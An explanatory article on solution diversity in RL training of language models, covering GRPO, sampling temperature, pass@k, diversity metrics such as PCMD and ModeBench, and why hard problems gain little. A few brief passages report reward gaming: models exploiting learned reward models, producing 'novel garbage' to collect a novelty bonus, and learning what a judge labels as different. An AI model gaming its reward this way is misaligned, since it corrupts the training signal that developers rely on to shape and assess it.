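# Solution Diversity in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models: Sampling, Exploration and Collapse

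## How a language model learns from its own sampled answers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model answers a problem several times, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the right ones more likely. Solution diversity is the variety among those answers. To find a triangle's area, the model might use base and height in one attempt and coordinates in the next, or it might repeat one method eight times in slightly different words. Diversity often shrinks as training goes on, which matters because training can only reinforce a method that appears in the samples.

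Researchers call this setting reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the score comes from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Much RLVR work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needed an extra network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how well an answer would score. GRPO replaces that network with the average score of several answers to the same question.

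DeepSeek's first GRPO runs used a learned reward model to score answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company switched to rule-based checking and trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model's single-answer accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Sampling an answer

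A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write an answer, it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, put this in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning: the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy, in other words, is the language model. The probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

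$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A rollout is one complete answer, including its reasoning. Since each token is drawn at random, two rollouts for the same prompt can diverge at an early token and become quite different answers.

Two settings control how random the draws are. The first is temperature. The model computes a raw score $u_i$ for each candidate token, divides it by the temperature $T$, and turns the results into probabilities:

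$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

A low temperature makes rollouts more alike by concentrating probability on the most likely tokens. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

The other setting is top-p, also called nucleus sampling, proposed by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With a threshold of 0.9, the third token in the example drops out and the other two get 0.67 and 0.33. Holtzman and colleagues wanted to remove the tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together carry enough probability to spoil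 a text. In training, this means that a token outside the set cannot be chosen at that point in a rollout.

### From marks to an update

In each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of prompts and samples several rollouts for each one. The rollouts for a single prompt form a group of size $G$. DeepSeek used groups of 64 for DeepSeekMath and 16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each R1-Zero step covered 32 prompts, for a total of 512 rollouts.

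A verifier then gives each rollout a reward $R$, normally 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For mathematics, the model writes its final answer in a fixed format and the verifier compares it with the known solution. For programming, the verifier runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on such tasks because it had found that the model being trained could exploit them in long runs. Because the verifier checks only the final answer or the test results, two correct rollouts earn the same reward even if they use different methods.

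The goal is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$. Nobody can differentiate through a verifier, but the probability that the model gave to each rollout is differentiable, and that is enough. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of the expected reward becomes an average over sampled rollouts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

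The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes rollout $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to go. Estimates of this kind are noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise, and as long as the baseline does not depend on the rollout it multiplies, the expected gradient stays the same. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage $A$, and the policy-gradient update, with learning rate $\alpha$, is

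$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ A(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), builds all the common algorithms on this expression. These algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of each update.

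GRPO estimates it from the group. For rollout $i$,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Take a group of 8 rollouts of which 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones add up to zero. Other groups of eight work out as follows:

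| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no signal | – |

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so when a rollout reaches the correct answer after some false starts, training reinforces the false starts along with the rest.

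The division by the standard deviation is contentious. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected that it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, later worked out the effect exactly. For 0/1 rewards with $k$ correct rollouts, the total GRPO update from one prompt is

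$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the averages of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the correct and the incorrect rollouts. So a lone success among eight gets a large advantage, but the prompt as a whole still pushes less hard than an evenly split one (0.331 against 0.5, for the same contrast between right and wrong). Without the division the factor is $\sigma^2$, and the gap widens to 0.109 against 0.25. Dropping the division thus makes rare successes count for less, which is a real cost if the rare success is the only example of a new method.

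Their result holds for the first update after sampling. Training code often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. GRPO then clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so the token gets no further push once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction.

### Groups that carry no signal

When all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which makes the formula undefined, so training code either sets the advantages to zero or discards the group. The reward provides a learning signal only when the group contains both right and wrong answers.

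If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, a group of $G$ answers is all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At $G = 8$, this is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time, and 66% for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts per problem. They found that 44% of prompts would give no signal with groups of 8, and 17% with groups of 64. These figures describe one fixed model, so they are an estimate of where a training run might start.

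In the GRPO runs in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of 8, an easy prompt contributed to an average of 5.26 steps per run, while a prompt that the study labels unlearnable contributed to only 2.14. The model therefore learned from hard problems less often, mostly because its eight answers to them were so often all wrong.

GRPO learns from a group of rollouts only when their rewards differ. Eight correct rollouts produce no update, whether they use eight different methods or repeat the same solution. On a hard problem, though, varied attempts can raise the chance that at least one succeeds, and one success among failures is enough to produce an update.

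### Exploration, entropy and the KL penalty

Exploration means trying answers to which the policy currently assigns low probability, in case one of them earns a reward, while exploitation means repeating answers that already earn rewards. Basic GRPO explores only through the randomness of sampling.

The usual gauge of that randomness is token entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are at position $t$:

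$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

Token entropy is zero when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Researchers usually track its average over positions and prompts. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) treats this average as a summary of how much the policy explores.

Entropy is spread very unevenly around that average. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half had entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words like "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction, while the low-entropy ones tended to finish a word or a formula. A fairly small share of positions therefore seems to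 determine the course of a rollout. But a high average doesn't prove that rollouts use different strategies, because a choice between equally likely words such as "thus" and "so" also has high entropy.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can drift. It subtracts $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the training objective. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek set the coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and in the later run it also replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. Many RLVR runs now omit the penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that it mattered when a learned reward model scored the answers, because such a model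 is accurate only on text close to its training data, and that a rule-based verifier removes this concern. Their argument concerns the accuracy of the reward and does not settle whether the penalty also protects variety.

### Counting success over several attempts

Single-answer accuracy, or pass@1, cannot show whether a model that usually fails on a problem would sometimes succeed. For that, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For one problem with success probability $p$ and independent samples,

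$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A problem that the policy solves 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@8 of 34% and a pass@64 of 96%.

Since $p$ is unknown, evaluators have to estimate pass@k from samples. Plugging the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased answer, which on average is too low. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw $n \geq k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

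$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. With 8 samples, 2 of them correct, and $k = 4$, there are 70 selections, of which 15 contain only incorrect answers, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The plug-in formula would give 0.68. Evaluators then average the estimates over all test problems.

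Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, as does one that solves every problem half the time, but the first has a pass@8 of 50% and the second 99.6%. When Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, it solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. They also found that higher temperatures worked best for large $k$, which they attributed to greater variety among the samples. However, pass@k only measures success, so a high score doesn't show that a model's correct answers differ from one another.

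### The policy supplies its own training data

Liu and colleagues used pass@8 to check whether base models were ready for reinforcement learning. They point out that if a policy never samples a correct answer to a problem, there is no reward signal and training cannot improve it. Similarly, a single strategy can go unrewarded on a problem the policy already solves, because the update contains terms only for the rollouts in the group. A strategy that appears in 5% of rollouts is missing from 44% of groups of 16, and one that appears in 1% is missing from 85%. A missing strategy earns no credit, however good it is. Meanwhile, the strategies that appeared and succeeded become more likely, and since probabilities add up to one, something else must become less likely. The missing strategy may then be even rarer in the next group.

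In supervised training, a rare example stays in the dataset however the model changes. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it samples itself, so it stops learning from any answer it no longer samples. This creates a problem because reinforcement learning improves a policy by concentrating it on answers that work, but depends on the policy's less likely answers to discover anything better. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University that presents a widely used variant of GRPO, describes an early sign of this problem. In the researchers' first runs, entropy fell quickly and the rollouts in some groups became nearly identical.

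## Deciding when two solutions differ, and measuring variety

Any measure of solution diversity needs a rule for when two solutions count as different. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solving $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$. One rollout applies the quadratic formula and writes out every step, another applies the same formula but simplifies at once, and a third factors the left side into $(x-2)(x-3)$. All three arrive at 2 and 3. There are three different solutions if we compare wording and one if we compare final answers, but most mathematicians would probably count two.

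| Basis of comparison | Long vs. short use of the formula | Formula vs. factoring | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | Different | Different | Almost nothing |
| Embeddings | Some distance apart | Some distance apart, perhaps no more | A small extra model |
| Final answers | Same | Same | Almost nothing |
| Canonical computation steps | Different | Different | A parser for the calculations |
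| Modes defined by a verifier | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | A new verifier for each kind of task |
| Strategies grouped by a judge model | Same | Different | A call to a large model for each problem |

### Tokens and embeddings

Token entropy takes almost no extra compute, since the model already calculates next-token probabilities. But it measures variety in wrong answers as well as right ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that a model can keep token entropy high by choosing at random among tokens that look plausible locally but lead to invalid reasoning. The entropy of whole answers has a similar flaw, because there are far more wrong answers than right ones and most of the entropy can come from the wrong ones.

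Another cheap option is to count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. The distinct-n score divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) showed that this score drops sharply as texts get longer, even when the words come from the same distribution. If training makes answers longer, the score can therefore fall with no real loss of variety. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this. For $T$ n-grams, of which $U$ are different, and a vocabulary of size $V$, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives it as

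$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right]}$$

The denominator is the expected number of distinct items in $T$ random draws. This corrects for length, but a paraphrase still counts as a new solution.

Embeddings are meant to get closer to meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a vector $e_i$, with similar texts getting vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score for $K$ answers is the average distance between pairs:

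$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked n-gram and embedding distances against human judgement. Its 17 annotators judged whether pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems used the same approach. Two annotators labelled each of the 80 pairs, and they agreed on 80% of them. Both distances sometimes rated different approaches as similar and matching approaches as different, for two reasons. First, correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach (the median word overlap was 61%), which obscures the part that differs. Second, light rewording, such as writing $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$, was enough to make solutions with the same approach measure further apart than solutions with different ones.

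In a larger test, existing metrics usually distinguished sets of solutions with one approach from sets with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two from three. A very low embedding score is therefore a useful warning, but a small change in the score is weak evidence about strategies. Lee and colleagues also studied DIVER, a training method that rewards textual variety. About 81% of the gain in textual diversity late in training came from greater variation among solutions with the same approach, and the number of approaches fell below that of the base model.

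More checks of this kind would help, but *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that human judgements of diversity are expensive, feasible only for small sets of texts, and easily swayed by the quality of the writing.

### When wrong answers count as variety

Diversity metrics are most misleading when they score all rollouts together, whether correct or not. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) compares several training methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. One of its metrics is equation diversity, the share of equations in a set of answers that are unique. R1-Zero-Div, a method that adds an entropy bonus to successful answers, scored 0.987 on this metric, against 0.513 for the base model. But its single-answer accuracy was 5.3%, against 20.9% for the base model.

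Keeping only correct answers removes much of this false variety. Another method, DQO, rewards distance between embeddings. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, its embedding diversity was 0.444 over all answers, against 0.076 for the base model. Among correct answers, the scores were almost identical, at 0.0487 for DQO and 0.0488 for the base model. The comparison is slightly rough because each model's score covers only the problems it solved at least twice, but it suggests that the extra variety came almost entirely from incorrect answers. Filtering doesn't fix a poor definition of diversity, though. R1-Zero-Div still scored 0.99 for equation diversity among its correct answers on MATH-500.

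Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) ran into the same problem in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* when they used novelty as a reward. Giving the bonus to every rollout made training unstable, since the model could increase its reward by "generating novel garbage". They therefore gave the bonus only to correct rollouts.

Counting different final answers is just as risky. If a problem has one right answer, all correct rollouts give that answer, so each additional answer counted is a mistake. The count makes sense only for tasks with many valid answers, such as colouring a graph.

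### Computation steps and strategies

For arithmetic tasks, a program can reduce each solution to a canonical form, so that trivial variants become identical. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, did this for Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A solver lists every valid expression and merges those that differ only in the order or grouping of sums and products. With the full set $S(x)$ of solutions to problem $x$ in hand, they could compute solution coverage:

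$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of solutions in } S(x) \text{ that appear in } n \text{ rollouts}}{|S(x)|}$$

Coverage is the only measure here that shows what the model has missed, but it requires a complete list of solutions, which nobody has for ordinary mathematics problems. For those, Zhou and Li extract the sequence of calculations from each rollout, tidy up the notation and count distinct sequences. This method ignores the surrounding prose, but it counts splitting $12 \times 15$ into $12 \times 10$ and $12 \times 5$ as a new sequence even though the idea is the same, and it may capture almost nothing of a geometric argument with few calculations.

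The deepest definition counts two solutions as different when their strategies differ, and for free-form reasoning, checking this currently requires another language model. Hu and colleagues give a judge model the problem and all the rollouts in a group, and prompt it to sort the rollouts by main idea, ignoring notation and verbosity. The judge is a larger model from the same family as the policy, for example one with 72 billion parameters for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Even without training the judge, running it on every group would take substantial compute.

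Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge and checked it against their human labels. It matched the labels 85% of the time and differed on only two of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed. From its groupings they computed the expected number of distinct strategies among 16 correct answers, fixing the number of correct answers so that accuracy wouldn't affect the measure. For the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, the result was 2.30 with GPT-5.2 as judge and 2.03 with a smaller Qwen model, so scores from different judges aren't comparable. Judges also become less reliable when training uses their verdicts as a reward, because the policy can learn what a particular judge labels as different.

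I would trust a validated judge most for free-form mathematics, but when a task allows an explicit rule in the verifier, the rule takes less compute and gives the same result every time.

### From modes to numbers

Once a rule assigns each correct answer to a solution mode, the remaining question is how to summarise the counts. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, separate two quantities. $P$ is the probability that an answer is correct, and $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that belong to mode $c$. The expected number of distinct correct modes in $K$ samples is then

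$$\text{distinct@}K = \sum_c \left[1 - (1 - P q_c)^K\right]$$

Each term is the probability that mode $c$ appears at least once. Every term includes $P$, so the count rises when the model becomes more accurate, even if the shares stay the same. Pass@k depends only on $P$.

To remove the effect of accuracy, d'Aliberti and colleagues use pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD):

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

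This is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers belong to different modes. Ecologists use the same formula, the Gini–Simpson index, for the diversity of species. It converts into an effective number of modes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c q_c^2} = \frac{1}{1 - \text{PCMD}}$$

Suppose three modes have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The squared shares add up to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so PCMD is 0.46 and the effective number of modes is about 1.85. The model has three modes, but its answers are slightly less varied than if it had two equally common ones.

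Now suppose that training raises accuracy from 20% to 90% while the most common mode grows from 70% to 90% of correct answers:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that an answer is correct | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Mode shares | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |
| pass@8 | 0.83 | above 0.99 |
| Distinct correct modes in 8 samples | 1.13 | 1.59 |
| PCMD | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Effective number of modes | 1.85 | 1.22 |

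The model's correct answers had become much more alike, but someone watching only pass@8 and the distinct count would conclude that the model had become more varied.

PCMD has to come from a finite sample. If $n_c$ correct answers fall in mode $c$, out of $n_+$ correct answers in total, the unbiased estimate is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{n_+(n_+ - 1)}$$

If six correct answers fall into groups of 4, 1 and 1, then 9 of the 15 pairs differ, giving an estimate of 0.6. Subtracting the sum of the squared observed shares from 1 would give 0.5, and this method's estimates are too low on average. With fewer than two correct answers, PCMD is undefined rather than zero.

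Squaring also gives rare modes almost no weight in PCMD, a weakness that matters for exploration. A model could lose a solution with a 1% share and its PCMD would barely change. Solution coverage, or a distinct count over many samples, detects that kind of loss better.

### ModeBench

To apply these measures, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of tasks whose verifiers identify the solution mode as well as checking correctness. It has five domains:

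| Domain | Task | Two correct answers share a mode if they... | Average known modes, Level 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph colouring | Fill in missing colours so that no connected points match | assign the same colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine numbers to reach a target | have the same expression tree, ignoring order in sums and products | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | return the same four divisors | 229 |
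| MathIR | Solve a linear equation with operations from a menu | pass through the same sequence of equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | use the same ingredients | 18.2 |

In one Python problem, a function must return a divisor of its input, excluding 1 and the input itself. The inputs are 18, 82, 91 and 93. There are four valid outputs for 18 and two for each of the others, which gives 32 possible combinations, or modes. The verifier runs the function in isolation and records what it returns. The reward during training ignores the mode, and the model never receives the list of valid modes.

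Each domain has five difficulty levels, with 384 training and 128 test problems per level. Level 2 has larger tasks, such as Countdown with four numbers instead of three. D'Aliberti and colleagues tuned Levels 3, 4 and 5 to be about as hard for Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively, as Level 1 is for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. They succeeded in every case except Level 4 of MathIR. The rule for what counts as a mode stays the same across levels.

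These rules are exact, but researchers still choose where to draw the lines. ModeBench treats (3 + 6) + 9 and 3 + (6 + 9) as different Countdown solutions, whereas Zhou and Li merge them. Two Python functions with quite different logic share a mode if they return the same divisors. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested a coarser rule that treats a divisor and its partner (such as 2 and 9 for 18) as the same. On Level 2 of the Python task, their remedy, which replays stored solutions, had produced 0.43 more modes per eight answers than ordinary training. Under the coarser rule, the advantage shrank to 0.08. ModeBench also requires short executable answers without written reasoning, so it measures variety among solutions but provides little evidence about variety in the thinking behind them.

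### Diversity before and after training

In the main comparison, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each Level 1 domain with three algorithms: GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, a variant that gives successes more weight when they are rare. They ran each setting with five random seeds, making eight passes over the training problems with 16 rollouts per group. PCMD on the test problems fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and domain. The drop was sharpest in Python, where the untrained model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, the model solved as few as 22 in more than one way.

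The smaller models also lost variety. Under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the average number of modes beyond the first in eight answers fell by 98–99% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and by 42–72% for Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-1B. Under Dr. GRPO, accuracy per answer rose in every domain at all three sizes, so a loss of correct answers cannot explain the drop in variety. In some cases the total number of distinct modes rose because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety, as in the worked example.

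PCMD covers only problems with at least two correct answers, and training changes which problems qualify. To compare the same problems before and after training, the team ran a further test on graph colouring and PantryPlan, with 64 new answers per problem, using only problems that qualified both times. Dr. GRPO lowered PCMD for all three models in both domains, and in all 30 training runs. I find this convincing evidence that RLVR narrowed these models on these tasks. But the models are small, and each learned a single artificial task, so the size of the drop may not carry over to large models trained on a broad mixture of problems.

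### Frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven frontier models through hosted services, with eight answers to each problem on Levels 1–3. The models were nearly always correct but used few modes:

| Model | PCMD | Effective modes | pass@8, Level 3 | Distinct modes in 8 answers, Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.320 | 1.47 | 99.6% | 1.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.302 | 1.43 | 100% | 1.79 |
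| GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 1.36 | 99.4% | 1.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.239 | 1.31 | 100% | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.226 | 1.29 | 99.4% | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.215 | 1.27 | 99.8% | 1.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.142 | 1.17 | 99.8% | 1.35 |

The PCMD column averages over the 13 combinations of domain and level for which all seven models had enough correct answers. The last two columns ignore formatting errors and leave out Python, where one model used a different interface. D'Aliberti and colleagues advise against reading the table as a ranking because the services differ in their sampling defaults and reasoning settings. The most diverse model with under two billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570, well above any of the seven, but it solved only 27% of its problems.

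More sampling helped surprisingly little. The team drew 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 480 problems. In graph colouring, the model found 1.7 to 2.6 modes per problem, depending on the level. In Python, it found 3.8 on Level 1 and about 1.4 on Levels 2 and 3, where the average problem has well over 300. On the two harder levels of MathIR, it found about one of at least five. The number of modes found had mostly levelled off by then. Going from 256 to 512 answers added almost nothing in MathIR and at most 0.07 modes on the harder Python levels, but it added 0.6 to 0.7 in PantryPlan.

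We can't tell from these data whether RLVR caused this. The developers have not fully disclosed how they trained these models, and d'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier versions to compare with. Pretraining, fine-tuning on worked examples and training on human preferences could all have contributed. The prompts also matter, because they ask for exactly one answer, so a model that keeps giving the same correct one is following the request. When the team removed the order-of-operations hints from the harder MathIR prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost 0.9 more modes per eight correct answers.

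### A short measuring protocol

1. **Fix the prompts and the definition.** Before training, choose problems that have several solutions and decide what counts as different. Lee and colleagues kept only problems with at least three confirmed approaches. Use the same problems, wording and judge or verifier for every checkpoint.
2. **Fix the decoding.** Keep the temperature, top-p, length limit and number of samples constant, since any of them can change the variety of the answers without any change in the model.
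3. **Collect enough correct answers.** Two per problem is the minimum for PCMD, but 16 gives a much steadier picture. At a success rate of 5%, that takes about 320 samples. Compare checkpoints only on problems where both have enough correct answers, and preferably on at least 30 such problems.
4. **Report accuracy and variety separately.** Give pass@1 and pass@k for accuracy. For variety, give PCMD or the number of strategies in a fixed number of correct answers, and add coverage if the full set of solutions is known.

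## Why variety matters before the model can solve a problem reliably

GRPO learns nothing from a hard problem until at least one rollout in a group solves it. Ordinary RLVR draws the rollouts independently from the same policy, so the chance of a success is pass@k with $k$ equal to the group size. It depends only on that size and on the policy's success rate $p$ on the problem:

| Success rate per rollout | Group of 16 | Group of 64 | Rollouts needed for an even chance |
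| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | 7 |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 693 |

Neither quantity measures variety. A policy that tries ten methods has the same chance as one that rewords a single method, provided that $p$ is the same for both. Variety matters because of what goes into $p$. If a share $w_s$ of the rollouts uses strategy $s$, and that strategy solves problem $x$ with probability $a_s(x)$, then

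$$p(x) = \sum_s w_s \, a_s(x)$$

Shifting rollouts to another strategy helps only if that strategy works better on the problem than the one it replaces. Suppose the policy's usual strategy solves a problem 2% of the time. If half the rollouts switch to a strategy that never works, the success rate $p$ drops to 1%, and the chance of at least one success among 16 rollouts falls from 28% to 15%. If they switch to one that works 10% of the time, $p$ rises to 6% and the chance rises to 63%. Nobody knows before training which of these will happen, so spreading the rollouts is a hedge that helps when at least some of the alternatives work.

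### Two strategies with the same accuracy

Suppose that strategy A always solves one half of the training problems and never solves the other half, while strategy B does the reverse. A policy's single-answer accuracy is then 50% however it divides its rollouts between them, but its pass@8 and its learning signal depend heavily on the division:

| Share of rollouts using B | pass@1 | pass@8 | Groups of 8 with a learning signal |
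| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.67 | 34% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.78 | 57% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.92 | 83% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.996 | 99% |

The policy that always uses A gets eight correct rollouts on every problem suited to A and eight incorrect ones on every problem suited to B. No group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts, so GRPO never updates the policy and accuracy stays at 50%. The policy that uses A and B equally often gets both in nearly every group, so training reinforces whichever strategy works on each problem. If the wording of a problem indicates which strategy works, the policy can learn to choose that strategy, and accuracy can approach 100%. Otherwise, the updates from the two kinds of problem oppose each other and accuracy stays at 50%.

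Even a 5% share for B gives a signal in a third of the groups, so a strategy can be useful without being common.

The example favors variety, though, because B is as good as A. If B solved only 5% of the problems (none of them solvable by A), giving it a tenth of the rollouts would lower pass@1 from 50% to 45.5% and raise pass@8 from 50% to 52.8%. This might still be worthwhile during training, when the policy can learn which problems to use B on, but it would be a bad choice for a finished model that gives each user a single answer.

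### Gains go to problems the model already partly solves

Real training runs start with problems of very different difficulty, and the average score doesn't show what happens on the hardest ones. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, examined the Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero Math run, which trained a 7-billion-parameter base model from the Allen Institute for AI on mathematics. He grouped the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME by how often the base model answered them correctly. Questions it never got right in 32 attempts were "hard", and he split the rest evenly into "medium" and "easy". The base model's average accuracy was 0% on the hard questions, 3.8% on the medium ones and 22.7% on the easy ones.

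The overall score rose during training, but most of the improvement came from the easy questions. At the end of training, most of the hard questions still had no correct answer in 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew where those who have much receive more. He proposes a training method, Never Give Up, that targets the hard questions.

Thirty questions is a small sample, but the sorting should, if anything, have made the hard set's results look better than they were. Some questions were probably put there because of bad luck in the first 32 attempts, and those would seem to improve on a second test even without training.

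The group arithmetic explains part of the pattern. With groups of eight, a training problem that the policy solves 22.7% of the time gives a signal on 87% of visits. A problem it solves 3.8% of the time gives a signal on 27% of visits, and one it never solves gives no signal.

Training can also make a model worse at hard problems. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* describes a typical run in which the share of problems with no success in 16 rollouts first fell and later rose. After step 150, the model failed on some problems that the base model could solve, while the share it solved on all 16 attempts kept climbing. The paper attributes this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems that already earn reward at the expense of progress on others. The policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update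 that makes it more consistent on an easy problem can also make it less likely to try something useful on a hard one.

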